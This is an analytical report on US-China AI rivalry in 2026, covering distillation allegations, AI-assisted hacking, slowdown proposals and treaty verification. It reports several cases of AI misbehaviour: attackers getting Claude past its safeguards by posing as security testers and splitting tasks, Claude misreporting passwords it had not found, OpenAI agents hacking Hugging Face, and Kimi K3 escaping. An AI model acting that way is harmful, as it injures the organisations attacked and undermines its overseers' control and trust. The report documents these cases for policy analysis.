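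Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users often go through proxy services, which resell access from accounts elsewhere. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that one technique distillers use, editing the conversation around a model's reasoning, also has legitimate uses. The company has now restricted such editing.

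### The allegations in numbers

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, OpenAI said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and that accounts associated with employees had hidden where their requests came from.

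Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a September report, it made new allegations against all three and also accused Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
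| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It accuses MiniMax of setting up its own proxy service through a shell company, and SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

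Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges for training, according to Anthropic.

The totals include relayed requests and jobs such as grading answers and cleaning data, so not every exchange is a training example. But even the smaller totals could matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report contained very little text compared with a model's initial training data, but they equalled nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to train its small reasoning models.

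Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account metadata and shared infrastructure. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders would need the account records to check these claims.

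### Beijing's reply

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. In 2025, DeepSeek had told reviewers of its *Nature* paper that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used might have contained some.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

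American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, a San Francisco developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model. This is only partly comparable to the copying Anthropic alleges, because Moonshot published K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids use from China and says the Chinese companies gained access through false identities.

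Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation itself is not illegal. The stronger legal complaints concern how the distillers got access. Anthropic says proxy services use stolen credit cards and access keys, which would be a crime in either country. But a developer that bought access from a proxy might not have known how the proxy obtained it.

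### How far independent evidence supports the accusers

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and customers may think less of a cheaper Chinese model if they believe it is a copy. Anthropic also lobbies for chip controls. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation "reinforces" the case for them, because Chinese progress would otherwise look like proof that the controls had failed.

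The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. These documents show Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, according to the Reuters article in Deccan Chronicle. The review supports the claim that the practice is common, but it can't confirm how many fraudulent accounts Alibaba or Moonshot used.

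Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better American safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, as The Business Times reported. If so, Zhipu was relying on outputs from American models to train it. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

The US government has endorsed the companies' account and gone further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of these campaigns. It says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory is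 not clearly independent evidence.

Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It says DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which could explain some of the other entries, but these two came out after the period the advisory gives.

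One accusation against Moonshot is also uncertain. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese models had come out too soon after their American rivals for this to be plausible. The short gap does not rule out distillation, because developers can add distilled data late in training. But Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot sent most of its relayed requests to Opus, an older line of models, and that Zhipu was the company that tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up.

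The evidence is strong that several Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale and evaded restrictions to do it. It is much weaker on how much of their progress came from distillation. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of their work, which is hard to reconcile with the original training methods that DeepSeek has published and other laboratories have adopted.

### Washington's crackdown

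The US government made many threats in 2026 but left most of the practical work to companies. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, Kratsios promised in a memo to work with American companies to identify distillation campaigns, Newsday reported. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

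All this came just before Trump's May trip to Beijing, which seems to have restrained the administration. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the administration considered blacklisting DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions before the meeting with Xi. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July, after Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

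*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Listing might have little effect. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but Anthropic says the company was still distilling Claude in July 2026.

Congress has focused on what the government buys. Zhou describes the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon and extend it to models distilled from Chinese ones. These measures would reduce Chinese companies' sales but would not make American models harder to copy.

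Companies have done more about the copying itself. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99%. According to Zhou, Anthropic puts its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, and accepts that it will lose revenue and disrupt some legitimate users. Zhipu's delay suggests the defences are having some effect, although the chip rules may also push back its release.

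### Hacking with AI

In its best-known report on AI-assisted hacking, published in November 2025, Anthropic said a group had used Claude that September against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into harmless-looking tasks. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

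Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's government denied involvement. Several security researchers complained that the report left out technical details that would let other defenders check its findings, such as the addresses and files the hackers had used. Anthropic was well placed to see what the hackers asked Claude to do, but outsiders have little basis for judging who employed them.

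Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case that is harder to attribute. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and targeted about 50 organisations worldwide. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. Some of the material they collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic did not name a government sponsor. The operators scanned foreign government networks but concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims in China.

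The same report describes Russian spies and French-speaking criminals using similar methods. Anthropic concludes that the approach it saw from a suspected state group in 2025 has spread to every kind of attacker it investigates. A skilful attack is therefore no longer good evidence that a government was responsible, which makes mistaken accusations between Washington and Beijing more likely.

Attackers have also used Chinese models, and some known cases involve Russians. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team attributed the malware with moderate confidence to a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls. A security researcher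 who examined the attacker's server found that the attacker had used both DeepSeek and Claude.

American officials have said more about what Chinese models could do than about proven attacks by the Chinese state. CAISI reported in 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This makes the DeepSeek model more useful to criminals, but does not show that the Chinese government wants them to use it.

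Distillation may add to the danger. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers used exercises built from known software flaws to copy the hacking skills of another American company's best model. GLM 5.3 later turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. If Anthropic is right, some of that ability came from an American model, but without its developer's safeguards.

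### Chinese accusations against the United States

China has also accused the US of hacking. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked the centre that keeps China's official time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that the NSA had stolen data from the phones of the centre's employees in 2022 through flaws in a foreign brand's messaging service. It also said damage to the centre could have disrupted communications, finance and power. Six months earlier, police in Harbin had accused three NSA employees of attacking computer systems at the Asian Winter Games.

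Beijing stated both attributions as fact. Outsiders have not been able to confirm either, though American intelligence agencies do spy on Chinese networks. The charge about the time centre was about conventional hacking, so China has made no accusation closely comparable to Anthropic's reports on Claude. Its complaints about AI mostly concern American dominance of the technology.

### The effect on cooperation

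These disputes give both countries reasons to share less. The exercises that Zhipu allegedly used to train GLM are much like those used to test a model's hacking skills. An American official who shares a good hacking test with China might also be giving a Chinese developer training material.

Defences against distillation also hinder safety research. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. But outside researchers study full reasoning to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers. The September advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. A Chinese laboratory running an honest safety test on an American model could no longer be sure it was seeing the model's normal behaviour.

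China also has reasons for caution. Anthropic's September report describes requests from some Chinese users that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed to Claude. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person, and others were building a police database. Anthropic also shares intelligence with the authorities, so Chinese security officials could easily conclude that anything an American AI company sees may reach American spies. That would make them less willing to let such a company, or CAISI, test an unreleased Chinese model.

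There is also evidence that the two countries have a common interest. Chinese organisations were the main victims of the Changsha group's break-ins, and DeepSeek exposed a Chinese technology company's plans by relaying them to Claude. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, and Beijing has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, neither of which required trust in Washington.

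The accusations have not stopped the official talks. On 9 September, a day after the American advisory, China's commerce ministry repeated that it was willing to discuss AI with the United States. The two sides held their first session on 20 September and announced the dialogue that week. The prospect of talks has probably restrained Washington more than the accusations have restrained Beijing, given the decision to spare DeepSeek.

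The evidence from 2026 still favors the view that these disputes reduce sharing. American companies have closed off access to their models' reasoning, and the two governments have not announced any joint action against criminals who use AI. The September agreement did not include Bessent's proposed protocol to keep advanced models from hackers. Some of the secrecy would have come anyway, since OpenAI was already hiding its models' full reasoning in 2024, before the dispute over DeepSeek.

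Proxy networks that use stolen cards and access keys would be a sensible first target for joint police work. Investigators could exchange account names and payment records without revealing how any model works or how to test it. But Chinese developers are among the networks' customers, so Beijing would have to cut off a service that helps its own companies keep up.

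## Proposals to slow AI development together

Shared tests and an incident channel would leave both countries free to build stronger models as fast as they can. In 2026, staff and executives at the leading American developers went further and asked for slower development. How much these companies could slow down depends largely on what China does.

### The July letter and Amodei's appeals

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to "support an international effort" to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The request does not name China. Nolan (2026)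 reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why they wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

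Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

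- each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously

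Amodei wrote that American companies should slow down only as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party allowed (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on distillation. In a CBS interview, he acknowledged that the two countries could probably agree on a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

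*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the appeal within a day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier, and Trump, who wants few limits on American developers, dismissed the idea. The companies may also need the government's permission to coordinate, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

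In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, as Parekh reported in December. Amodei again asked for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the planned incident channel.

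*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected that Anthropic wanted to set the pace of a race it was winning. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, since a rule that slowed every American developer equally would keep it in front. But the rule would bind Anthropic too, and the case for caution does not depend on who makes it.

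The industry also has to persuade politicians that going more slowly is safe, after helping to spread the argument that losing to China would be a disaster. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes years of similar appeals by technology executives. Anthropic has itself argued that democracies must lead in AI.

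### Replies from China

Beijing treated Amodei's September essay almost as if it were American policy. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China from AI innovation would itself increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

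Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation but was openly trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". A state newspaper chose these experts, so they may not represent Chinese scientists in general, though several prominent Chinese scientists have signed the IDAIS calls for verifiable red lines.

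Chinese developers have said little officially. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gave the frankest response on a personal blog. Liu wrote that deliberately delaying the company's training would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, and felt there was "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The post also said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it.

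These reactions are poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a balanced offer, because Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter chip controls and explicitly aimed to keep China behind. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says he thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Eight days after the essay, Chinese officials discussed AI with Bessent in New York, so their anger at Amodei did not stop safety talks with the US government.

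### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against the slowdown. Arithmetic supports this view if the United States slows down alone. If American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed while China's pace stays the same, China will catch up after sixteen months, because the Americans will have made only eight months' progress in that time. A three-month lead would last six months.

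Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. To gain one year, US developers would have to work at half speed for two years, and they would lose twelve months of their lead over China, which is more than most estimates of that lead. His condition that the US stay ahead therefore rules out the slowdown he wants unless the lead grows or China slows down as well. He wants chip controls to widen the lead, but those controls are a large part of why Beijing treats his proposal as hostile.

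The arithmetic probably overstates the loss, because China's pace depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and they would have less to copy if new American models came out more slowly. A narrow slowdown would also lose less. If a company built two much stronger models in a year, the waits in Amodei's plan would add up to four to six months, but its researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

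It is also unclear what China would gain from a lead of a few months. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and trained people, so a better leaderboard score would not let China dominate anyone. This argument is good if AI keeps improving steadily, but weaker if the first country to automate AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one, as Amodei fears.

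A large American lead could be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if its leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Chinese leaders would have the most reason to act before the lead became permanent.

The claim that slowing down helps China is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown by the United States alone than against a short one that fits within its lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a short slowdown would not be enough. He expects that making very advanced AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would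 pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing to China.

### Why both countries race

A simple game shows how two countries can end up racing even if both would be better off slowing down. The payoffs are illustrative. In each cell, the US payoff comes first and China's second.

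| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows how the United States and China could both race to develop AI even though both would do better by slowing. In this example, if China slows, the United States scores 4 by slowing and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. The United States therefore scores higher by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both race and score 2, when they could have scored 4 each by slowing. Axios used the term "prisoner's dilemma" in July for the competition between American developers.

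Now suppose the two countries have agreed to slow down, and a country that cheats has a probability *p* of being caught early. If it is caught, both countries race and it gets 2. If it escapes detection, it gets 5. On average, cheating yields 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 5 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement yields 4, so it is the better choice if *p* is greater than one third. With an even chance of getting caught, cheating yields only 3.5.

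Verification does not have to be perfect in this example, but it must be more reliable when the prize for racing alone is bigger. If a lone racer got 8, cheating would yield 8 − 6*p*, and *p* would have to exceed two thirds to deter it. With the original prize of 5, a 10% chance that a mistaken accusation would end the agreement would lower the average value of keeping it to 3.8, and *p* would have to exceed 0.4.

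Good verification also cannot start an agreement by itself, because a country that expects its rival to race from the beginning still gets a payoff of 2 by racing and 1 by slowing.

The payoffs change if racing also endangers the country that races. Suppose the risk of an accident that would harm both countries cuts the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. If China slows, the United States now does better by slowing too, since it gets 4 instead of 3, even if nobody can detect cheating. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. An outcome where both countries slow is now stable, but so is one where both race.

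Each government's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If *q* is the probability that China will slow, the United States gets 1 + 3*q* on average by slowing and 2 + *q* by racing, so slowing is better if *q* is above one half. Talks can help in this version because reassurance alone may change the outcome, whereas in the original game a country that felt sure its rival would slow would still race.

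A real accident would probably lower the other payoffs as well, including those of a country that had slowed down. Governments' beliefs about the danger also matter more than its true size. If Chinese leaders think American warnings are a trick, they are still playing the original game, however dangerous AI is.

### How to catch a cheat

Washington and Beijing have no system for checking each other's AI development, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". To detect a secret project, inspectors would look for things that are hard to hide, such as chips, buildings, electricity and people.

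Counting chips is a natural place to start because few factories can make advanced ones. Records of production and sales would show roughly how much computing power each country has. But smugglers have already moved many thousands of Nvidia chips outside those records, and Beijing would have to share Huawei's records as well. A count also would not show how a country uses its chips.

Inspectors inside data centres could learn more. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later report how it trained the model, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that the results matched the records. This could expose a developer that lied about a large training run at a declared site, but it would not find an undeclared site. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors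 into military data centres, where a secret project would be safest. Developers also use the same chips to serve customers and to run AI agents that do research, and inspectors might struggle to tell these uses apart.

Energy monitoring can help find undeclared sites. A hundred thousand H200-class chips, with their servers and cooling, use roughly 140 megawatts, and satellites can see the substations and cooling equipment that such a site needs. However, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would need only about 3 megawatts, which a large factory can use without attracting attention. Electricity use also does not show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

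Staff know what their employers are doing. California's law on frontier models protects some employees who report serious dangers, but an engineer in either country who told the rival government about a secret project could go to prison for spying. Reports may also come very late. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and the West learned the scale of its weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

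Several weak methods can be useful together. If each of the four independently had a 15% chance of exposing a cheat, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 48%, above the one third in the game. In practice they would often fail together, because a military site with smuggled chips, its own power supply and carefully chosen staff could defeat all four.

### Progress that needs few extra chips

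Better training methods are a deeper problem, because they let a developer build a stronger model without extra chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the main threshold for reporting a model to the government under President Biden's 2023 executive order, developers could still build stronger models below that limit as methods improved.

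Ten thousand H200s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. A site that size would use around 14 megawatts, far less than the largest AI data centres. Any fixed limit would also weaken as training becomes more efficient. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer two years into the treaty could stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start.

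Researchers need computing power to try out new ideas, so limits on chips could slow the discovery of better methods. However, counting chips would not reveal that a developer had found one.

A treaty could instead limit models' capabilities. This would require testing models before release, while developers are still using them internally. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could do this testing in the United States, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But developers in either country would be very unlikely to give evaluators from the other the same access as employees. Each country could appoint its own evaluators and share their conclusions, but then Washington would have to trust that Beijing's evaluators were free to report a violation.

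American companies have not agreed on what they would limit. Leicht asks whether a "paced" developer is one that keeps its systems below certain levels of ability, restricts its computing power or moves staff from new systems to existing ones. Inspectors from two rival governments could not enforce a limit that the developers had not yet defined.

### No deal or a narrow one

One reason to expect no deal is that the two countries want incompatible things. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. American leaders want that outcome, and Amodei makes it a condition of slowing down. Even if the two governments agreed on terms, each would suspect the other of continuing development in secret. Better training methods are making secret development easier, and the winner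 of the race might gain a lasting military advantage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both governments' belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Goldstein and Salib think pressure could produce a mutual deal, and they want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling", which presumably means restricting China's access to computing power. In the game, such restrictions would lower China's payoff from racing. But four years of chip controls have not produced a binding safety commitment, and a threat works only if Washington is willing to drop it when China agrees.

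Supporters of a narrow deal would let the race continue and ban only things that neither government wants. They could start with models that help terrorists make biological weapons, which even Amodei considers a possible subject for a treaty. A country would gain very little by secretly breaking such a rule, so the agreement could work with weak verification. The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons had the same advantage. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published the day before Xi and Trump met in Washington, advised low expectations but argued that talks could prepare for more serious coordination later. It noted that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had all recently acted outside the limits of their tests.

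A narrow deal might build the inspection methods and working relationships that a wider agreement would need, but it would not give developers the extra time that Amodei and Lifland want. It could also give both governments an excuse to go no further, particularly if they could claim that a ban on AI-made bioweapons had dealt with the problem.

The two camps disagree partly about facts that nobody has yet established. If automating AI research brings a sudden and lasting advantage, a country would gain so much by cheating that only near-perfect verification could sustain a broad slowdown. If progress stays gradual, a country that discovered cheating after a few months could still catch up. It also matters how small a secret project can be and still reach the frontier, and how quickly better training methods are reducing that size.

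Evidence about accidents could also change minds, especially in Beijing. OpenAI says it paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kimi K3's escape in August gave Moonshot and Chinese regulators a smaller case of their own to examine. If a more serious escape led Beijing to hold back a leading Chinese model, that would be good evidence that Chinese leaders see racing as a danger to themselves. A broad agreement would then look much more likely.
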